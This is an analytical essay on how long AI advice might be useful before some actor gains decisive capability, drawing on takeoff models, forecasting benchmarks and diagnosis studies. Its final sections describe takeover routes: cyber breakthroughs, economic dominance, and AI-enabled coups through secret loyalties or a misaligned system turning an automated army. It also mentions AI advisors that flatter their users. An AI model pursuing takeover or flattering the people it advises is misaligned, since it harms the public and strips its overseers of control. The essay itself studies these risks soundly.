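# The window between useful AI advisors and decisive AI capability under different takeoff speeds

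## The question and the ideas it rests on

The window between useful AI advisors and decisive AI capability is a possible period when AI systems give advice good enough to improve important decisions, but none is yet strong enough to dominate everyone else or let its holder do so. Governments and companies will have to make hard choices about powerful AI, such as whether to slow it down and what to agree with rivals, and during the window they could make those choices with better help than anyone has now. They could do a great deal of this in ten years but very little in three months.

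The chief executive of Elicit, which makes AI tools for searching and interpreting scientific papers, posed the question at The Curve, an AI conference, in October 2025: "Will AI make us wise enough fast enough?" The written version of the talk, *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, begins with examples of such wisdom. In one, someone asks what would happen if California tried to secede, and an AI system gives forecasts and conditional forecasts that the person can inspect step by step. In another, a social network shows beside each account how truthful its owner has been across about 300 checked claims. The speaker thought that people could build many such tools with the AI of 2025, and that getting them adopted might be the most important part.

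The "fast enough" half depends on a view that many people in that audience shared. In this view, AI reaches human level at some point, companies use it for AI research, and progress accelerates. A period of risk and opportunity begins and lasts until superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speaker guessed this period would last "maybe 6-12 months?"

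That guess was an aside with a question mark attached, and it isn't based on a calculation. The six to twelve months also run from the start of rapid AI-driven progress to superintelligence, which is a different period from the window. People have longer to use good advisors if those advisors already exist when the acceleration starts, and less time if some actor can reach a commanding position well before superintelligence.

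### Two dates and the difference between them

The length of the window is a subtraction:

length of the window = date of decisive capability − date of useful advice

The window's opening date is the useful-advice threshold, the point at which AI advice improves important decisions beyond what the decision-makers would manage without it. An AI advisor is a system that people consult while still making the decisions themselves. The closing date is the arrival of decisive capability, meaning enough AI capability for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one actor, human or AI, can dominate all others. Changes in defences can move the closing date even if the AI stays the same, because a model that could overwhelm a world with poor computer security might fail to overwhelm a better-protected one.

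The window's opening and closing dates can each be defined in several ways. One person might date the opening to when an AI system first beats unaided people on a forecasting test, another only to when a government has been shown to make better decisions with AI than without it. For the closing date, some would choose the full automation of AI research, because they think the leader would then gain a permanent lead, and others would choose the arrival of superintelligence.

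Two forecasters can agree on every fact about how AI will progress and still disagree about the window, because they define its start and end differently. Suppose the first expects useful advice in early 2026 and counts only superintelligence, expected in early 2029, as decisive. That gives a window of three years. The second doesn't count advice as useful until there is proof of better public decisions, which she expects in mid-2028, and she regards fully automated research at the end of 2027 as already decisive. Her window is minus six months, so useful advice arrives too late.

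Real forecasts show the same sensitivity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound alike. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The study also describes people with similar training, in the same organisations, who reach very different conclusions from the same data.

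### Takeoff, from Good to Christiano

Most thinking about the closing date goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not establish how long each round of redesign would take. It might be an afternoon or a decade, and the length of the window depends heavily on which.

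Later writers used the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and they sorted takeoffs by length. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three classes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As summarised by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A fast takeoff would leave no time to consult anybody once it began, while a slow one would leave time for several generations of politicians. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are usually vague, which makes the durations less exact than they look.

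Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for a gradual but steep takeoff. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI, and the slightly worse AI will already transform the world. He expected the gap between the two to be years, not months or decades. He also proposed a test that doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times anything the world economy has sustained. Christiano's "slow" therefore falls within Bostrom's "moderate", and readers who assume both writers mean the same thing by "slow" will be wrong by decades.

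A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output happens when AI output grows from 100 to 300 percent of human output, because the total then rises from two units to four. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was about 1 percent of human output. Total output almost doubles over those four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though AI grows from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

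Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion using an economic model of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson forecast about three years from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. This total of about four years starts from AI well below human level, so it isn't comparable with the talk's six to twelve months.

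The window can also open before takeoff starts, because an AI system might give useful advice on some decisions while it is still worse than people at most jobs. In that case, there would be a window before takeoff even if takeoff itself lasted only days. Economic tests such as Christiano's can also miss the end of the window, because a small group could gain decisive power while output statistics still look ordinary. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's kind of model, distinguishes capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on the world grow).

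### AI that does AI research

Good's machine redesigned itself. In the modern version of the loop, a company's researchers use the current model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This speeds up their research, so the next model arrives sooner or is better, and it speeds up the research further. No step requires a machine that surpasses humans at everything, only a model that helps somewhat more than the last one. Whether the loop then speeds up or levels off depends on how hard the next improvement is.

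AI progress comes mainly from hardware and software. Hardware progress means more and better chips, with the data centres and electricity to run them. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. The slides combine the two as effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a company triples both its chips and the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute rises ninefold.

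Software and hardware improve at different speeds. A company can copy a better training method to all its machines almost at once, but someone has to manufacture, install and power each better chip. AI can help with hardware too, by speeding up chip design or attracting investment that pays for more chips, but companies still have to make the chips and build the data centres. In a software-driven takeoff, AI improves training methods fast enough to accelerate progress without more chips. If the supply of chips, energy and data centres limits the pace, progress is hardware-bottlenecked, and the window probably lasts longer.

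Even the software loop needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. The compute available for experiments limits how much a company gains from having AI write its code. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, further gains in coding matter less and less once experiments become the constraint. Progress then depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the model, the fastest takeoffs usually happen when taste improves quickly enough to more than offset that difficulty, so that each doubling of capability takes less time than the last.

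Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a rough conversion between speeding up researchers and speeding up AI progress. Suppose AI assistance doubles the overall pace of progress at a company whose supply of chips is growing at the usual rate. Software has to supply all of the extra speed, so software progress must run perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding software improvements, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. After several months at the new pace, the company has used up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Cotra calls this number very uncertain. A tenfold speedup is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passes outside, which would help the company much more than hiring ten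 times as many people.

### The forecasters' milestones

People who forecast takeoff have largely stopped using "artificial general intelligence" as a milestone because it means too many things. The AI Futures Project replaces it with a sequence of narrower milestones. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe it as an AI that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The group's 2025 model has a more exact test. Using 5 percent of the company's computing power, the AI must be as productive alone as the human coders would be without any AI.

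An automated coder may still have poor research taste. When an AI also matches the best human researcher in research taste, the project calls it a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs people for any part of AI software research.

Both of these concern work inside an AI company. Top-expert-dominating AI is broader, because it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States if placed in today's economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It needn't automate them all at the same time, because there may not be enough chips, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

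Superintelligence comes last. The project defines it as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of what people mean by takeoff happens between an automated coder and this point.

None of the milestones marks the opening or closing of the window. An automated coder could be useless on trade policy. A top-expert-dominating AI would almost certainly be able to give good advice, so its arrival gives a rough latest date for that ability, but the advice might not be honest or trusted. Decisive capability also depends on other people's defences, which none of the milestones takes into account. The project calls its translation from research skill to general capability very rough.

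### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's production software as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. But code is only part of research, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that by the company's own measure Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet" about an AI that designs its own successor with no human help.

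The best outside evidence on the loop comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October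 2026* (2026) discloses.

Forecasters nonetheless revised their estimates substantially. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such a researcher likely to arrive during 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They named the METR report as the largest reason. Such a large shift in under three months, based mainly on one company's partly secret figures, is a reason to treat any date for the window's closing as provisional and not to assume that it is far off.

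The companies also have stronger models than the ones they release. METR's review covered unreleased models, and in informal self-reports that Cotra cites, Anthropic staff estimated that internal models sped up their work about twelvefold. An earlier METR study found that people tend to overestimate such gains, but the stronger models do exist, and a ministry or a newspaper can't use them. The public's advisors are therefore less capable than the systems that are shifting the date when the window closes. It is harder to judge how good those advisors are from the acceleration figures, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which decisions about war or taxation rarely have.

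## When AI advice becomes good enough to matter

People can reasonably set the threshold for useful AI advice at three levels. The lowest is the ordinary-user threshold, where AI advice improves the decisions of someone with no special training and no expert to call. At the expert threshold, it is as good as a competent human specialist's advice. At the strategic threshold, it beats what the best groups of people can produce on questions about what a government or company should do while others respond. Elicit's chief executive made a similar distinction in the talk at The Curve, between projects that raise the floor by helping everyone reason better and projects that raise the ceiling by doing better than any human does now.

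### One minister, three kinds of advice

Suppose a minister in a mid-sized country has to decide whether to support a treaty under which the United States and China would slow AI development, with technical checks on what happens inside data centres.

An advisor past the ordinary-user threshold could explain the draft in plain language to a busy minister with no background in AI, summarise the arguments on each side and tell her when parliament has to vote. She would probably decide better with this help, provided the facts are right. If the advisor gives her the wrong date for the vote, she might have done better without it.

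An AI advisor past the expert threshold could do the work of an arms-control specialist, such as pointing out how a country might hide computing power from inspectors or estimating the chance that two governments will both ratify a treaty within two years. How much this adds depends on the staff a foreign ministry already has. A large ministry with its own specialists mainly gains speed and saves money, while a ministry with no arms-control staff gains knowledge it didn't have. The window can therefore open earlier for a small state than for a great power, even with the same AI system.

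An advisor past the strategic threshold could compare whole courses of action for a minister, such as signing an agreement, refusing, waiting, or signing only if the inspections get stricter. It would work out how Washington, Beijing and the neighbours would react to each, and sometimes find an option that her best people had missed. People who hope AI will help humanity through takeoff are mostly counting on this kind of advice. It is also the hardest kind to test, because the minister will take only one course and never see how the others would have turned out.

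### Goldhaber's conditions

Good advice to one minister wouldn't achieve much, since a treaty needs several governments. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber describes what AI advisors would need to steer the whole transition. People must turn to them and trust them, and that trust must be warranted, which requires advisors that consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. The advisors must also share a foundation of methods, so that different advisors and their users can rely on one another's reasoning. If all this holds, Goldhaber argues, the advisors would recommend avoiding an intelligence explosion if and only if it really is dangerous, and humanity could coordinate around the recommendation.

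Reliable methods might lead to shared ones. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, perfectly rational agents who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing. Goldhaber treats shared methods as a separate condition because real advisors won't be perfectly rational.

Goldhaber sketches two ways the coordination might happen. In one, everybody has a truthful advisor, people learn that nearly everybody else has reached the same view of the danger, and this common knowledge stops the race to superintelligence. In the other, governments that could sabotage each other's AI systems all receive the same good strategic advice, so they are less likely to blunder into a conflict. The step from shared beliefs to joint action is weak in both. Two governments can agree about every fact and each still prefer that only the other slow down, as in a prisoner's dilemma.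 His partial answer is that the advisors would also recommend hardware and institutions for checking compliance, which could change what each side gains by cheating but would have to be built first.

Goldhaber lists six ways the whole idea could fail:

- Advisors might flatter each user and entrench what that person already believes.
- It might be too hard to check that their advice is wise.
- Ideological bias might creep in, especially about AI itself, because the companies building the advisors have a motive to play down catastrophic risks.
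- Many groups will claim to make truthful AI, and users might not be able to tell which ones do.
- Reliance on advisors might be the start of a slide in which people lose control over decisions.
- Trustworthy advisors might take much longer to build than merely smarter AI.

The window is also hard to date because advice is hard to check. AI could cross the strategic threshold without anyone being able to show that it had. Some of the other failures are easier to measure. In 2025, Elicit's chief executive was surprised by how few tests existed for traits such as flattery, loyalty to the company that made the model, and calibration, which is whether events a model calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. He complained that a user could still change a model's estimate just by asking whether it had considered some argument. A minister with strong views would sway her AI advisor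 this way without noticing.

### What ordinary users get

The autumn 2026 test of chatbots on the US midterm elections is a good check on the lowest threshold because it used questions that voters ask. Researchers put common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. They covered 63 close races and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents the results on behalf of Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the work. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. For 5.9 percent, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

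Results varied widely by chatbot and language. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Voters who asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when the US broadcaster NPR reported on them.

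Other testers found worse results. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which the error rate on basic information reached 48 percent.

Voting rules are hard for a chatbot because they are local and change often, but easier in that somebody has published the right answer. A treaty decision depends much less on small local facts and much more on judgment, so the 13.9 percent figure could be too high or too low for it. The test also had no comparison group of voters looking things up without AI, so we can't tell whether the chatbots left people better or worse informed than they would have been. Still, the results show that a minister should check any date a chatbot gives for the parliamentary vote, and that two ministers who use different chatbots may start from different facts.

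To reach the useful-advice threshold, AI must improve people's decisions as well as give accurate answers. Researchers can test this by randomly giving some people AI advice and comparing their choices with those of people without it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested this in real healthcare with a month-long field experiment that gave patients access to generative AI before they saw a doctor. The doctors' clinical decisions shifted, each time in the direction of the AI's advice. This is evidence that AI advice can influence experts even when it reaches them only through a client, but that influence does harm when the advice is bad.

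*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) distinguishes whether AI advice changes clinicians' decisions from whether it improves them. Each clinician worked through four randomly chosen cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, three of them with AI advice. The study compared the quality of the aided decisions with that of the unaided ones, and with the estimated quality of always following the AI. If the aided decisions were worse than that estimate, the clinicians had rejected good advice, and if they were better, the clinicians had caught some of the AI's mistakes. Public decisions need the same comparison, but a ministry can't easily run one because it doesn't face the same treaty many times.

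The condition that advisors share methods looks doubtful even for financial advice. In the experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), people in South Korea divided a pension among eleven investment products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choices. GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios and GPT-4o more cautious ones, although both came from OpenAI and had the same products to choose from. These models are old, and the newest ones may agree more often. But if two governments' advisors differ this much on how much risk to accept, having access to AI won't lead the governments to the same view of a treaty.

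### Diagnosis, where the answer is known

The largest reported lead of AI over trained professionals on a difficult judgment is in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come back. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them, according to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

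The gap is so large that it is hard to argue that AI can't match professionals at gathering evidence step by step. But Microsoft compared the system with individual generalists, on cases that a hospital would normally send to specialists, and didn't test teams of specialists. The system also worked alone on simulated cases, so the study measured the quality of its possible advice but not what doctors would do with it. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

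Diagnosis is also easier for an AI than treaty advice in several ways. Each case had one correct answer, which doctors had already established, and the disease didn't change in response to the diagnosis. Medical journals contain thousands of similar cases, while the minister has only a handful of loosely similar treaties to draw on. She also faces a rival government that is trying to guess what she will do.

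### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting comes closer to politics. Its questions are about events that nobody can look up yet, and the recognised human standard is the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

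In late 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a large benchmark for AI forecasters, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, found that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd.

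The first claims that AI had matched superforecasters were weak. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported a system statistically indistinguishable from them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, found that nobody had tested these claims rigorously enough to rule out noise or leakage, where a model asked about a past event finds the outcome in its search results. One system it examined scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but only on two rounds of questions that had already resolved.

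The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41 percent of the time. The same system ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

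Good Judgment, a company that sells the work of human superforecasters, objected within weeks. The human scores date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the best trial evidence shows that teams beat individuals. The company also suspects that AI forecasts copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, an AI forecaster only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied on market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but most of these points are sound.

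The copying objection affects the human baseline too. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price they were given. On these market questions, an AI that matches superforecasters is therefore about as good as a price the minister could look up herself. The AI is more useful to her on the many questions that have no market.

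Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids both the old baseline and the copying. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus pools each side's forecasts and compares the two. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The scores since 2024 come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

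| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

This is the best evidence that AI has caught up, and it answers much of Good Judgment's complaint. It doesn't prove exact equality, because the spring round had only 99 shared questions and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been somewhat better. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

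Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with the AI company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) withdraws that view. He now thinks that human judgment often stands in for analysis that people lack the time to do, and an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, paid 8 dollars for an AI forecast that took five minutes. It put the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040 at 7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent from a second AI and 5 to 10 percent from a human superforecaster. Even if AI forecasters never improve, officials could use them for hundreds of decisions that wouldn't justify hiring a team.

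### Why a good forecast is not yet good advice

Alexander also asked two AI forecasters about a treaty much like the minister's, a US-China agreement to slow down AI with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander, who belongs to a movement that is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, set the numbers aside because he thought this was not the kind of question AI forecasters are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look".

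Even if the forecasts are right, the minister doesn't know what to do. She can't tell from a 1 percent chance of a treaty whether her support would raise that chance, or how valuable a treaty would be. De Neufville argues more generally that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They need to know why it is likely and what would change it.

Conditional forecasts, which estimate what happens if somebody takes a particular action, come closer to what she needs, but AI is weaker at them. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than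 an average smart person.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose relations between the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad. The minister's country supports the treaty 80 percent of the time when relations are good and 20 percent when they are bad. China complies 70 percent of the time when relations are good and 20 percent when they are bad, whatever the minister does. China then complies in 60 percent of the cases where she supports the treaty (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) and in 30 percent of the cases where she doesn't (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20). The conditional forecasts differ by 30 points even though her decision has no effect on China's compliance.

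An advisor can correct for this by making separate forecasts for good and bad relations, and for every other background factor that matters. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but only somewhat expensive for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing the idea in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect. Success would be encouraging, though the other players in the game are much simpler than the Chinese government.

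Forecasters also have a poor record on AI itself, which is the subject of the treaty. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI forecasters underestimate progress too. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. An advisor that expects slow progress will tell the minister that the treaty can wait. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think AI questions pose a special problem, but most of the errors have been underestimates.

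There is very little direct evidence about strategic advice. The Metaculus contest pools separate forecasts, and Microsoft compared its system with doctors working alone, so neither compares AI with a group of people planning together. Even in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment where participants play city managers and receive advice from AI or a human expert, they make forecasts rather than propose policies.

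### Possible opening dates

For an ordinary user, the window had probably opened by late 2025. By then, models were better than the typical member of the public at forecasting, which many decisions depend on, and they have improved a great deal since. The voting errors show that advice about local or fast-changing facts is a serious exception. If the standard is proof that people make better public decisions with AI, the date would have to be later, because experiments so far have shown more clearly that AI influences people than that it improves their decisions.

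AI reached the expert threshold on some kinds of questions during 2026. The spring and summer contests support that date for short-term forecasts, and Microsoft's study supports it for diagnosis by a generalist. Good Judgment still disputes the forecasting result and says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small. On conditional questions, which matter more to a minister, the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best humans in November 2026.

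This evidence does not show that AI had crossed the strategic threshold by December 2026. If the window opens only at that threshold, its opening has to be placed in the future, and there is no good basis yet for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute expects results from a new benchmark of conditional forecasts in early 2027. If AI matched the best superforecasters on it, that would be the first solid sign that AI is close to the threshold.

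## When AI capability becomes decisive

The window closes when some person, government, company or AI system could dominate everyone else. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes from his book. The actor must be able to defeat or control all the others, even if they join forces, so being the strongest country or being able to win a war against the second strongest isn't enough.

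The definition concerns what an actor could do, whether or not it acts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. The window would still have closed, because everyone else's choices would depend on the holder's restraint.

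### Hard cases

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Americans had few bombs at first, had to deliver them by aircraft and couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union with them. The monopoly was probably not decisive by Bostrom's standard. It might have become decisive if it had lasted another decade, since the United States was building more bombs and better aircraft every year.

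Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example. A state whose hacking systems were six months ahead of everyone else's could break into banks, ministries and power grids. But its victims would still have their armies and factories, and they could disconnect and repair their machines and hit back with ordinary weapons. The lead would be decisive only if the attacker could disable nearly everyone's weapons at about the same time and keep them disabled until it had taken physical control.

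A firm with superintelligence but no factories is harder to judge. It could design weapons that nobody can match, but other people would have to build them, and the government could cut off its electricity. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Chan and colleagues are less sure that such a workforce would speed up technological development much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. The firm might not need its own factories if it gained control of a government that has them. Kokotajlo imagines a company doing this through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery".

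Even an enormous lead is therefore not decisive if it ends before its holder has used it to gain control. How long gaining control takes depends on how the holder tries to do it.

### A military or cyber breakthrough

This route needs AI that is far better than any rival at designing weapons or breaking into computers, and a way to use the result against all rivals at once. A cyber attack could take only days, because an attacker can copy a new hacking system to thousands of machines within hours. New weapons take longer because someone has to test them, build them in large numbers and get them into position, which might take months for cheap drones and years for a missile shield.

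Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies by asking how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. This is a good objection to a lead of a few months at today's pace. It has less force against AI that could rebuild a country's industry, though rivals could respond during the time that rebuilding would take.

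### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy dwarfs all the others. Forethought explains that countries growing at the same constant rate keep their relative sizes. If growth speeds up, as it might once AI can do most work, the country that is further along grows faster at every moment, so its share of world output rises. Forethought concludes that the leader in AI could end up producing more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard.

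No country now earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. To reach half, a country that starts with a quarter must triple relative to the rest of the world, which takes about 1.6 doublings. To reach 99 percent, it must grow almost 300-fold relative to the rest, which takes about 8.2 doublings. If its economy doubled every year while the rest of the world's doubled every two years, it would gain half a doubling each year. It would pass half of world output after a little over three years and reach 99 percent after about sixteen. A company that starts with 1 percent would need about five more doublings than the country to reach either share.

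Control of half the world's output may be the more important threshold. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's review suggests that an AI with more than half could probably take over by ordinary military force. Either way, this route takes years and requires AI that can run factories and building sites as well as offices. Rivals would see it happening but would have no attack to respond to.

### Taking over a state from within

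Rulers have always depended on people who can refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that check. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems.

AI would solve an old problem for dictators. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that they need police officers, censors and bureaucrats, but the most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous. Dictators have usually chosen loyalty over talent and governed badly as a result. With AI, they could watch their subordinates more closely or replace them.

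Armies have a similar check, because officers and soldiers may use their own judgment in narrow circumstances, such as to refuse an illegal order. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that this check weakens as autonomous systems replace people. In the extreme case, a single hack, insider or misaligned system could turn a decisive share of the force against its own side.

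The AI on this route has to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably enough that a ruler no longer needs them, but it needn't be superintelligent. The coup itself might take days, but the state would first have to automate much of its army and administration, which would probably take years.

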